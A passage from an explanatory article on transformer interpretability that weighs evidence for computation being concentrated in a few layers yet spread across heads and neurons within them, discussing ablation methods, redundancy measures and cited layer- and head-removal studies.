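# Is computation in transformers concentrated in a few layers and spread out within them?

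## What the claim says and how it can be measured

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, in a language model, predicts the next one. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer has a stack of layers, each containing many smaller units that run in parallel. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks produce their outputs, look for the units responsible for particular behaviours, such as naming the city where a landmark stands.

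Results from different groups suggest that, for a given behaviour, a few layers do most of the computation, and that many units within those layers share it, so no small set of units accounts for most of what a layer does. Nobody appears to have stated these two claims together as a general law. Groups report one or the other, on different models and with different tests, and their findings depend a good deal on how they define a unit's contribution to the behaviour.

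### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019 that is still widely used in interpretability research, has 768 numbers per token. Each layer in turn adds its output to this vector, so at any depth the vector equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Information passes between layers only through the residual stream.

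A layer has two parts. The first is the attention part, which consists of several attention heads. Each head picks out positions in the text so far, takes information from the residual stream there, and adds it to the stream at the current position. The second is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) or feed-forward part, which consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the MLP's output as a sum, $\sum_u n_u w_u$. Here $n_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$, a single number, and $w_u$ is a fixed vector that the neuron multiplies by $n_u$ and adds to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons.

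The outputs of attention heads add up in the same way. Programmers usually implement attention by stacking the heads' outputs and multiplying the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals running each head separately and summing the results. Heads in one layer all receive the same input, so removing one doesn't change the outputs of the others. Removing it can only affect later components, starting with the MLP of the same layer. The same holds for the neurons of a single MLP.

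After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum (leaving aside a normalisation step), so we can calculate how much each head or neuron adds directly to a given token's logit. These direct contributions leave out how each part changes the input of later parts. Because of these indirect effects, removing two parts together can do much more or less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

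### Removing a part

Ablating a component means replacing its output and measuring how much worse the model performs. There are three common choices for the replacement.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, which also removes any constant amount the component adds regardless of the text. Later layers were trained with that constant present, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information. Ferrando and colleagues warn about this problem. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a dataset, which keeps the constant and removes only what varies from text to text. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which removes groups of heads from several models, treats mean ablation as the conservative choice for that reason.

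Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the one it takes on another prompt, which preserves whatever the two prompts have in common. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Using activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while using activations from the Italian version of the original sentence changes the language but keeps the landmark.

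Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation on one scale. They take pairs of statements, one true and one false, and define a dose that equals +1 when a neuron has its original activation, −1 when it has its activation on the partner statement, and 0 at the midpoint. If a neuron's original activation is 6, on the true statement, and its activation on the false one is 2, then a replacement value $v$ has a dose of $(v-4)/2$. Resampling from the false statement gives −1, and a dataset mean of 3.5 gives −0.25. Zero ablation gives −2, so it pushes the neuron twice as far past the midpoint as the false statement would, which is more than deleting the signal. Two groups that both report an "ablation" may therefore have changed the same neuron in quite different ways.

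The choice between mean and zero ablation sometimes makes little difference. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) ranked the components of small transformers by their gradients and by the damage caused by ablating them. On a task of reversing number sequences, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 with mean ablation and 0.73 with zero ablation. On a sorting task, it was 0.27 with mean ablation and 0.34 with zero ablation.

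### Needed, or enough?

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, but not whether it is sufficient. Either can be true without the other, so researchers also use activation patching, which copies a component's activity from one run into another. In what Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, researchers run the model on a corrupted prompt, copy in the component's activity from a clean prompt, and check whether this restores the right answer. In what they call noising, researchers copy activity from the corrupted run into the clean one, which amounts to resample ablation.

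Their example of why the direction matters has three components, A, B and C, of which only C connects to the output. If C needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both. Denoising A alone restores nothing because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, noising A or B alone has no effect because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. A researcher who only ablates single components would conclude that A and B are irrelevant in this second network. Real models contain such arrangements, and they also show self-repair, in which later components change their output to compensate for an ablated one.

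*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) points out that the rest of the model is still running during patching, so a restored answer does not prove that the patched heads could produce it without the other components. A stricter test removes those components. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) applies this test to 192 heads in six layers of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with four heads singled out beforehand. The score is the error per bit, where 0.5 is chance.

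- Removing the four heads raised the error on three of four tasks from between 0.22 and 0.27 to between 0.43 and 0.47. On the fourth task it went from 0.05 to only 0.07.
- Keeping the four and removing the other 188 gave errors of 0.48 to 0.50 on every task, about the same as keeping four random heads.

On three tasks, four of the 192 heads are nearly indispensable but far from sufficient. Whether "four heads do the work" therefore depends on whether the experiment tests necessity or sufficiency.

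### Two halves that can come apart

Across-layer concentration means that a few layers account for most of the damage when whole layers are removed one at a time. Within-layer distribution means that no small set of heads or neurons in a layer accounts for most of what that layer does. A model can have either property without the other, both, or neither. Existing results resemble each of these four cases, though they come from different measures.

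In the full pattern, computation is concentrated in a few layers and spread out within them. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports something close to this in a tiny transformer with four layers of four heads. After the model has learned its task, zeroing any one of the four heads in the first layer raises the loss by 3.1 to 3.7 nats. Midway through the transition in which the model learned the task, heads in the second layer mattered about a tenth as much as heads in the first.

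Computation can be concentrated both across layers and within them, so that only a few layers matter and one or two units in each account for most of the effect. Ahmad and colleagues find that a single neuron in layer 18 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, accounts for 52.7% of the model's total effect on a true-or-false verdict. In three other models, a pair of neurons accounts for between 54% and 57%.

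In Geneformer, a transformer for data on gene activity in single cells, computation is spread out both across layers and within them. The model has 18 layers of 18 heads. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranks these 324 heads by how well they recover known gene regulation. Removing 20 random heads hurt the model's predictions significantly, and the top-ranked heads mattered less than random ones. Scrambling attention patterns and removing MLPs also revealed no site where computation is concentrated.

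Computation is distributed across layers but concentrated within them when many layers contribute, each through one or two heads. *HydraHead* (2026) provides evidence of concentration within layers. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, several layers contain both heads that are critical for long texts and heads that can be replaced with almost no loss in performance.

### Two measures and a worked example

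Comparing such results calls for numbers that mean the same thing everywhere. Let $d_i$ be the damage from removing unit $i$ alone. The effective number of units is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i d_i\right)^2}{\sum_i d_i^2}.$$

It equals 1 if a single unit causes all the damage, and it equals the full count if all units cause the same damage. (It assumes that no $d_i$ is negative. Some heads make a model worse at a task, so that removing them helps, and one has to treat these separately.)

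If removing each layer of a four-layer model on its own lowers accuracy by 2, 40, 3 and 5 points, the drops sum to 50 and their squares sum to 1,638. The effective number of layers is the square of the first sum divided by the second, 2,500/1,638, or about 1.5 out of four. The second layer alone accounts for 80% of the total drop, so this model satisfies the first half of the claim, that computation is concentrated in a few layers.

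For the second half one has to look inside the second layer. Say that it has four heads and, to keep things simple, that its MLP contributes nothing, so that removing all four heads costs the same 40 points. The single-head damages could still be almost anything. What relates them to the joint damage is the superadditivity ratio:

$$R = \frac{d_{\text{joint}}}{\sum_i d_i}.$$

| Damage from each head alone | Sum | Joint damage | Ratio | Effective number of heads | What it indicates |
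|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38, 1, 1, 0 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1.1 | One head dominates |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 4 | Equal shares |
| 1, 1, 2, 1 | 5 | 40 | 8 | 3.6 | Redundancy |
| 40, 40, 40, 40 | 160 | 40 | 0.25 | 4 | Every head needed |

Only the top row is concentrated. The other three have nearly the same effective number, and a researcher could fairly call any of them "distributed", but they need different explanations. When the heads have equal shares, each supplies a quarter of the effect, so explaining one head explains a quarter of the layer. When the heads are redundant, several can each do the same work, so studying one may reveal the whole mechanism even though removing it changes almost nothing. When every head is needed, removing any one disables the behaviour, but each probably handles a different step or condition, so studying one alone explains very little. The two three-component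 networks above fit the same scheme. With A and B as the units, the ratio is infinite for the either-or network and 0.5 for the both-or-nothing network.

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) first removed heads one at a time and then removed all but one of the heads in a layer. The second experiment helps to distinguish the rows. In the toy model, keeping a single head would lower the score by 30 points if the heads contribute equally and by 40 if every head is needed. It would lower the score very little if the heads are redundant and any one of them can do the job alone.

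*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports redundancy among attention heads in GPT-2 small. The model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three heads contribute most to that answer. The model prefers the right name over the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Removing all three heads changes this preference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each one alone. The heads are in more than one layer, so the result is evidence of redundancy, but not of redundancy within a single layer.

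Papers use these names inconsistently, which makes them easy to misread. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* treats joint damage far above the sum as a sign of redundancy, as in the table. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), on flattering and yielding answers in Gemma-2-9B-it, calls ratios above 1 synergistic and ratios below 1 redundant, and *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), on medical language models, does much the same. Both usages make some sense, because redundancy can mean backup, where each unit compensates for the loss of the other until both are removed, or overlap, where two units feed the same result and removing the second does little further damage.

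If removing more heads never helps, the ratio for $n$ heads cannot fall below $1/n$, because the joint damage is at least as large as the worst single damage, which is at least the average. The minimum is 0.25 for four heads and 0.5 for two. *Gotta Catch them all* reports a ratio of 0.235 for two heads in layer 22, so removing both changed the output less than removing the more important one alone. This suggests that their effects partly cancel. "Every head needed" would be the wrong description of these two heads, and "mutually substitutable" does not seem right either.

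The ratio can mislead in other ways:

- It is unstable when the single damages are small. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* computes the joint damage minus the sum, divided by the sum, which is $R-1$. Its largest value, +0.678, comes from dividing 0.122 by 0.180. For the model with by far the strongest effects, the value is −0.237, from a sum of 7.628. The paper rightly bases its conclusion on the raw difference.
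- Authors divide by different things. Ye reports a 14-fold superadditivity on the sorting task, from a joint loss of 43.8 points of accuracy against 3.1 points per component. That is the joint loss over the mean single loss. If each joint removal covered two components, as the paper's pruning test does, the ratio to the sum would be about 7. The ten training runs also vary enormously. In one, the single losses averaged 9 points and the joint loss was 14; in another, single removals slightly improved accuracy and the joint removal cost 73.
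- A single number can hide a mixture. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) scores redundancy and synergy separately for pairs of heads in GPT-2, and finds heads that are nearly invisible when tested singly but contribute noticeably in pairs.

The choice of score matters at least as much. Suppose a model prefers the right answer by 3 logits and two heads contribute 2 logits each. Removing either head leaves the answer right, but removing both makes it wrong. Measured by accuracy, removing one head does no damage and removing both does 100%, so the heads look perfectly redundant. Measured in logits, removing one head does 2 logits of damage and removing both does 4, so each head accounts for half of the combined effect. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against accuracy and other all-or-nothing scores in exploratory work for this sort of reason, and generally prefer the difference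 in logits.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) shows the problem in real models by studying what vision-language models do when a picture contradicts what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together flips the answer in some examples, and in 85.5% of those, removing any one head alone does not flip it. But removing single heads does shift the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. The heads would therefore seem redundant if we counted only flipped answers, even though the margins suggest that many of them each contribute part of the effect.

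### What "general" would require

A general claim would require the same pattern across tasks, models, sizes and kinds of data. The pattern is a low effective number of layers relative to the model's depth and a high effective number of units inside the layers that matter, with a ratio that shows which kind of distribution it is.

Tasks already differ. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identifies small sets of neurons that carry a behaviour, and scores damage by KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities move. In a set of six neurons tied to the word "an" and a following vowel, one neuron recovers most of the behaviour alone, and still its removal from the full set barely changes the prediction. In a set that copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.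 (Neurons are a debatable unit in any case, because of superposition, the storage of more features than there are units.)

Results also differ between models. The 85.5% that *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* reports for Qwen-VL 7B drops to 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounts for 60.3% of the group's effect. A given head may also do different things in separately trained copies of the same architecture, so *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares heads across such copies. A general law could still hold if computation were distributed in the same way each time, even if the particular heads changed.

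The cleanest experiments tend to use very small models, which makes it harder to judge whether the claim holds across model sizes. An effective number of 1.5 layers is weak evidence of concentration in a four-layer model but would be strong evidence in one with eighty layers. Patterns found in English text also may not hold for other kinds of data, such as the gene-expression data used to train Geneformer.

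Comparisons also need to use the same test. *No Free Swap* (2026) finds that how redundant a transformer's layers appear depends on the experimental protocol. Two papers that disagree about concentration may therefore disagree about the model, or they may only have replaced its original activity with different things (zeros, an average or activity from another prompt).

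## The view that layers are the functional units

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream before the next one starts, so one can naturally think of a layer as one step of the computation. On this view, a model does each job at a particular depth, using the heads and neurons there together. Removing the layer that does a job should then destroy that ability and leave others largely intact, while removing a single head should have little effect. The strongest evidence that particular layers matter for particular abilities concerns mathematical ability.

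### Removing layers one at a time

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed layers one at a time from two open models, Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Qwen-2.5-7B (28 layers). To remove a layer, they set all its attention and MLP weights to zero, so that the residual stream passed through it unchanged. They then tested each altered model on 1,000 school word problems from the GSM8K test set and 500 harder problems from MATH500.

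Accuracy depended most on a few layers. In Qwen, removing layer 23 did the most damage, and removing the layers around it caused smaller losses. In Llama, removing layer 15 or 18 did the most damage. Removing one of these critical layers cut accuracy by 60 to 80%.

Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23. Asked how long someone who reads 8 pages in 20 minutes needs for 120 pages, it correctly worked out 0.4 pages per minute and divided 120 by 0.4, but got 2,400 instead of 300. Llama without layer 15 also set up the problem correctly, but calculated 20/8 as 4. Two examples prove little, but they suggest these layers may matter more for calculation than for reasoning in general.

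Nepal and colleagues repeated the experiment on four versions of each model: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, and one trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. The same layers were critical in nearly all of them, at every level of difficulty and in all seven subject areas of MATH500. The researchers conclude that pre-training sets the pattern and later training preserves it. But the four versions of each model share the same pre-training, so the eight models provide only two independent examples.

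Their own results also include a counterexample. The same models that had critical layers for one task had none for TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. No layer stood out, and the largest drop in accuracy was only 10 to 30%. This presumably leaves out the earliest layers, since Qwen could not produce coherent text at all without layer 1, nor could Llama without one of its first two layers.

The contrast may partly come from the length of the answers. Suppose removing a layer gives each token a 1% chance of being wrong, and one wrong token spoils the answer. A five-token trivia answer would still be right 95% of the time, but a 100-token worked solution only 37%. The same damage would look minor on TriviaQA and critical on GSM8K. This explanation is weaker for the versions of Llama that the researchers told to think step by step on trivia as well.

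Concentration as defined earlier depends on the total damage, so a few critical layers do not guarantee it either. Many small losses can add up to as much as two large ones. If two of Llama's 32 layers each accounted for a loss of 70 points and the other 30 for 5 points each, the two critical layers would make up slightly less than half of the total, and the effective number of layers would be about 8. If the other 30 accounted for only 1 point each, the effective number would be about 3.

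Nepal and colleagues also removed the attention part and the MLP part separately. Both parts contributed in Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15. In Llama's layer 18, removing the MLP did about as much damage as removing the whole layer, while removing attention did little, so the MLP seems to be the functional unit there. They did not test individual heads or neurons, so their results don't show how widely computation is spread within any of these layers.

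To get some idea of what the critical layers do, they grouped the token vectors into clusters after the first layer and again after each later layer. They compared the groupings using normalised mutual information,

$$\mathrm{NMI}(C,D) = \frac{2\,I(C,D)}{H(C)+H(D)},$$

where $I$ is the information that groupings $C$ and $D$ share and $H$ is the entropy of each. The value is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for unrelated ones. On mathematics it fell sharply between layers 13 and 18 in Llama and between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen, which are the ranges that contain the critical layers. On trivia it barely fell. The researchers conjecture that the critical layers relate tokens of different kinds, such as numbers and operators. They call this analysis exploratory, since it used one long prompt per task, and they note that the trivia prompt had less variety to regroup in the first place.

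### Four stages of inference

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, another family of open models. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token in ordinary text, except when the changes were at either end of the network. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two was catastrophic in some. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them.

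*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had similarly reported that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. This is compatible with the results on mathematics, because perplexity averages over all tokens, many of them easy. A model could therefore lose much of its ability to do arithmetic with hardly any change in perplexity.

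Lad and colleagues propose that a model goes through four stages. Part of their evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to get a provisional prediction.

1. In detokenisation, early layers join pieces of words and names into wholes. Attention heads there look mostly at nearby tokens, and one head in Pythia 2.8B gathers the pieces of long words such as "refurbishments".
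2. In feature engineering, layers up to about the middle work out what the words mean in context. A simple classifier that reads the stream is best at telling a river bank from a robbed bank around the middle of the model, although the provisional prediction is still very uncertain there.
3. In prediction ensembling, which starts about halfway, the provisional prediction approaches the final one. Neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and they are most common at about 85% of the depth.
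4. In residual sharpening, the last layers remove unlikely candidates. Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and running a block of late layers twice makes the prediction more confident.

There is some evidence that neurons in the third stage share work. Lad and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of 32 neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than those that used any single one. This shows that the information is spread over several neurons, but not that the model combines it the way the classifiers do.

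The stages support a division of labour by depth, but each stage covers a range of layers. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer may contribute to several stages. Their swapping experiment also counts against treating a single layer as the unit. If two adjacent layers can be swapped with little loss in performance, neither can be performing a step that has to happen at exactly that point. Lad and colleagues attribute this tolerance partly to the residual stream, which provides many paths to the output, and partly to self-repair.

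### Abstract reasoning in the middle

The middle layers seem dispensable for ordinary text, but they may matter for reasoning. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026) looked for abstract reasoning in five models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families. They recorded the strength of each attention head's output while a model worked through ten GSM8K problems, then scored every pair of heads on composition and preservation. A pair scored high on composition if the two heads together carried information over to the next step that neither carried alone, and high on preservation if each head separately carried over the same information. In Qwen3-8B, the heads that scored higher on composition were mostly in middle layers, and those that scored higher on preservation were mostly in outer ones.

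A second test used patterns of words. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" follow the same rule, ABBA, but share no words. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on one vocabulary to recognise such rules from what a layer adds to the stream, then tested it on the other vocabulary. The classifier transferred best in the middle layers, where the words themselves were harder to identify. The middle layers therefore seem to represent the rule separately from the words.

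Both tests are correlational, so the group also removed parts of the models. They skipped an earlier layer $s$ and measured how much this changed the update $\Delta_l$, which is what a later layer $l$ adds to the stream:

$$D(s,l) = \frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \tilde{\Delta}_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert},$$

where $\tilde{\Delta}_l$ is the update after the removal. Skipping middle layers tended to cause the largest changes. In Gemma3-12B-IT they also removed heads cumulatively and measured accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy fell most when they started with the heads that scored highest on composition, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they started with the heads that scored highest on preservation.

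The head experiment is good evidence that the composition score picks out useful heads. It is weaker evidence about depth, because the group excluded the first and last layers, so it cannot show that outer heads matter less. The composing heads' location also varies a lot between models. They are in an early-to-middle region in Qwen3-4B, spread over a wider range in Qwen3-14B, interleaved with preserving heads in Llama, and in a broad and noisy region in Gemma. Zhang and colleagues count all of these as the same pattern because the composing heads are away from the outermost layers, but almost any location in a 36-layer model would meet that criterion.

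### Skipping and repeating blocks

Changing the order in which layers run is a more direct way to find boundaries. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) took every group of adjacent layers in the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B and either skipped it or ran it twice. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions from six subject areas of the MMLU-Pro test.

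The researchers found two boundaries, one at layer 6 and one at about layer 25. Accuracy collapsed when they skipped or repeated a block that included layers from both sides of layer 6. Skipping blocks was harmful up to about layer 25 and roughly neutral beyond it. Running layers 18 to 22 twice improved accuracy. The same two boundaries appeared when the researchers compared the provisional predictions at different layers, so the blocks that tolerate rerouting consist of layers with similar outputs. The researchers describe this result as correlational, and it comes from one model and one benchmark.

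They did this to prepare for reproducing Polar, a system by Li and colleagues (2026) that searches for a separate sequence of layers for each question. The sequence can skip or repeat blocks of up to four layers. Across six models, Westerhoff and colleagues confirmed that skipping blocks solves more questions than the normal order, repeating blocks solves more than skipping them, and combining the two solves the most. Harder questions needed more repetition.

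This suggests that layers are reusable functions, but the search tries many sequences and rewards those that give the correct answer, so some will succeed by luck on multiple-choice questions. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the sequences for MMLU-Pro overfit to the position of the right answer among the options, and that undoing one change in a successful sequence usually brought the error back. Polar also includes a small network that chooses a sequence without knowing the answer. In Westerhoff and colleagues' set-up, its first choice was the normal order on every model. In Li and colleagues' set-up, it improved accuracy, but only by repairing the format of the answers. The boundaries in Qwen3-8B are therefore better evidence of functional organisation than the gains from rerouting.

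### Do the critical layers coincide?

These results all show that depth matters, but they place the important layers differently.

| Work | Measure | Where intervention does most damage |
|---|---|---|
| *Tuned Lens* | Perplexity | First layer |
| Lad and colleagues | Next-token predictions | First layer, and last layers in some models |
| Nepal and colleagues | Accuracy on mathematics | Earliest layers, then 15 and 18 of 32 (Llama) or 23 of 28 (Qwen) |
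| Zhang and colleagues | Change in later layers' updates | Middle layers |
| Westerhoff and colleagues | Multiple-choice accuracy | Blocks that cross layer 6 of 36 |

Some of the disagreement disappears once we check whether removing a layer harms some abilities more than others. The first layer turns raw tokens into a form that later layers can use, so removing it ruins mathematics, trivia and everything else. This general damage is little help in locating a particular behaviour. Llama's layers 15 and 18 are better candidates for where mathematics takes place, because removing them hurts mathematics much more than trivia.

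The critical layers for mathematics are about halfway through Llama-3.1-8B but about four fifths of the way through Qwen-2.5-7B. In Qwen3-8B, however, skipping layers in the last third does little harm on multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues report that skipping a middle layer disturbs later layers more than skipping the first one, which is hard to reconcile with Lad and colleagues' finding that losing the first layer wrecks the output. The models and tasks differ, so these results don't strictly contradict each other, but they don't point to a common location for reasoning.

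Nepal et al. and Lad et al. both used zero ablation, which adds some uncertainty too. A layer could look critical merely because later layers depend on its constant output. Repeating the experiments with mean ablation would help rule this out.

A bigger problem for the claim is that a block of adjacent layers can contain many layers. In Qwen3-8B, the region between the two boundaries has roughly 19 layers, more than half of the model. If each of them contributed equally to a task and the other layers contributed nothing, the effective number of layers would be about 19, which is too many to call "a few". Tests on single layers can also miss a block whose layers are redundant, so a flat curve like the one for trivia could mean either many small contributions or a few interchangeable layers. The superadditivity ratio for whole blocks would help distinguish these, but Nepal and colleagues leave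 such interactions between layers to future work.

So far, there is good evidence that computation for mathematics is concentrated in a few layers in two models, but only weak evidence that this holds generally. Most of the experiments support a looser claim, that different ranges of layers do different jobs.

### How many heads does a layer need?

The idea that many units share the work inside a layer goes back to experiments from 2019, before today's large language models. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig tested an English-to-French translation model and a version of BERT, an early Google language model, that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The translation model has a six-layer encoder that reads the source sentence and a six-layer decoder that writes the translation. It has 18 attention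 layers with 16 heads each: six within the encoder, six within the decoder, and six through which the decoder reads the encoder's output. BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads.

Zeroing one head at a time in the translation model's encoder made a statistically significant difference to translation quality for only 8 of the 96 heads, and quality improved for four of those 8. A second experiment cut one attention layer at a time down to its best head, chosen on separate data. Each of BERT's 12 layers could run on one head without a significant loss, and so could half of the translation model's 18, though not all layers could be cut at once.

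Reducing the last encoder-decoder attention layer to one head lowered the model's BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to human translations, by 18.9 points. Doing the same to any other layer lowered it by at most 2.75. If the few tiny gains are counted as zero, that one layer accounts for 67% of the total loss, and the effective number of attention layers is about 2.1 out of 18. The need for several heads in this model is therefore concentrated in one layer, which is a fairly good fit for the claim that computation is concentrated in a few layers and spread out within them. However, the loss does not show that all 16 heads in that layer share the work, because three or four might have been enough.

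Layers that can run on one head are harder to interpret. Their heads may be redundant, or one head may dominate. The layer might also lose all its heads without harm, in which case its attention contributes little to the task and we can't learn how the work is divided by keeping one head. The best head's score alone does not distinguish these cases.

Research on translation from the same year suggests that computation is concentrated within layers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much each encoder head contributed to the model's top prediction, and found that a few heads in each layer mattered much more than the rest. Many of these had recognisable roles, such as attending to a neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject. In the first layer, the most important head attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

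They then gave each of the 48 encoder heads a gate that could close during further training, with a penalty for every open gate. The model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model with 10 heads on one English-to-Russian dataset, and within 0.25 BLEU with 4 heads on an easier dataset of film subtitles. Four heads can occupy at most four of the encoder's six layers, so at least two layers had no attention heads left. Attention, at least, seems to be concentrated both across layers and within them.

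But the encoder kept training while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take over work from the ones that were removed. The experiment therefore measures how few heads a model can learn to work with, which may be far fewer than it was using before. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* removed heads without retraining, so its result is better evidence about the original model. Neither experiment removed MLP neurons, and computation may be distributed differently among those.

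How many heads a layer needs also depends on the task. *Chop Chop BERT* (2021) applied the one-head test to VisualBERT, a 12-layer model that answers questions about pictures. For some types of question, certain layers needed only one of their 12 heads. For questions about colours or what people in the picture were doing, almost every layer needed more than one. Most heads in a layer had about the same influence in this test, which is closer to the even sharing that the claim requires.

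Later theoretical work may explain this variation. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that dividing a layer's capacity among several heads reduces interference between the relations it has to represent, until each head becomes too small to represent them well. This would explain how heads can specialise even though some are redundant. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that, in a toy model with either of two variants of the usual attention formula, heads can be pruned until roughly one remains per hidden feature in the data. If large models behave similarly, a layer may need about one head for each feature it handles in a task, so the number needed would vary between layers, and each of those heads would have its own role.

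## The view that a few heads and neurons do the work

Many interpretability researchers look for units smaller than a layer. They expect a behaviour to depend on a small number of heads and neurons, each with a describable function, and they call these components and the connections between them a circuit. Most circuits span several layers, because later components use what earlier ones have added to the residual stream. The layers involved could still be few, so this view is compatible with computation being concentrated in a few layers. It conflicts with computation being spread out within those layers if one or two units perform most of a layer's computation.

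### Two early circuits

The best-known circuit continues a sequence that has appeared before. If a text mentions "Zelda Okafor" and later "Zelda" again, a good guess for the next word is "Okafor". Treating each name as one token, a model can make this guess with two heads:

1. In one layer, a previous-token head copies information from each position to the next. At "Okafor", the residual stream now indicates both that the token is "Okafor" and that "Zelda" came just before it.
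2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Zelda" attends to the position whose stream indicates that "Zelda" came just before, which is the position of "Okafor".
3. The induction head copies "Okafor" from there to the current position, which raises the logit for that token.

Elhage and colleagues described this circuit in small two-layer models. It needs at least two layers, with the previous-token head in the earlier one, because heads in the same layer receive the same input. If both heads were in one layer, the stream at "Okafor" would not yet contain information about the token before it when the induction head compared positions. The induction head could find the first "Zelda" by matching the token itself, but copying from there would only produce "Zelda" again.

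In this idealised version, removing either head breaks the circuit, so the superadditivity ratio for the pair is 0.5 and the effective number of layers is 2, however deep the model is. Computation would then be strongly concentrated both across layers and within them. In real models, a wider group of heads contributes to induction.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end. Wang and colleagues could remove most of the other components with little effect on the task. Their work was one of the first nearly complete accounts of a behaviour in a real language model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues,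 2026) describes the task as the most widely used for testing circuit-finding methods.

### Small sets of heads

Later work automates the search for important heads. In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) represent a concept such as "dog" or "French" as a vector in the residual stream. For some concepts they take the vector from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the stream down into many features, few of which are active at once. They then score each head by how closely its output aligns with that vector, averaged over texts that involve the concept.

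Gemma-2-2B-it has 26 layers of 8 heads. For each of four concepts, five heads scored clearly higher than the rest. The five for "French" were all in layers 15 to 26. When the researchers multiplied these heads' outputs by −1 and asked the model 3,188 questions in French, the share of answers in French fell from 85% to under 2%. Across all their concepts and models, they report that only 3 to 10 heads are crucial.

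Five heads are fewer than one layer of this model contains, so the result contradicts the claim that computation is spread out within layers, at least for choosing the language of the answer. But multiplying a head's output by −1 subtracts twice what the head had been adding. This is a stronger intervention than removing the head, and it may push the model away from French as well as removing the signal to use it. The score also favours heads that output the concept directly, and would miss earlier components that determine which language to use.

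The sets also do not always correspond to a single concept. After the same treatment of the "San Francisco" heads, the model listed New York, London, Chicago, Los Angeles and San Antonio as cities in California. Su and colleagues suspect that the feature they started from was a mixture of meanings.

There is better evidence for heads that retrieve information from a long text. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, hid a relevant sentence in a long text and asked questions whose answers depended on its meaning. Earlier methods looked for heads that attend to the very token the model then outputs. Those methods miss a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and adds information favouring "Yuki", the name of the person the question is about. The new method instead calculates how much a head's attention to one position contributes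 to the logit of the right answer:

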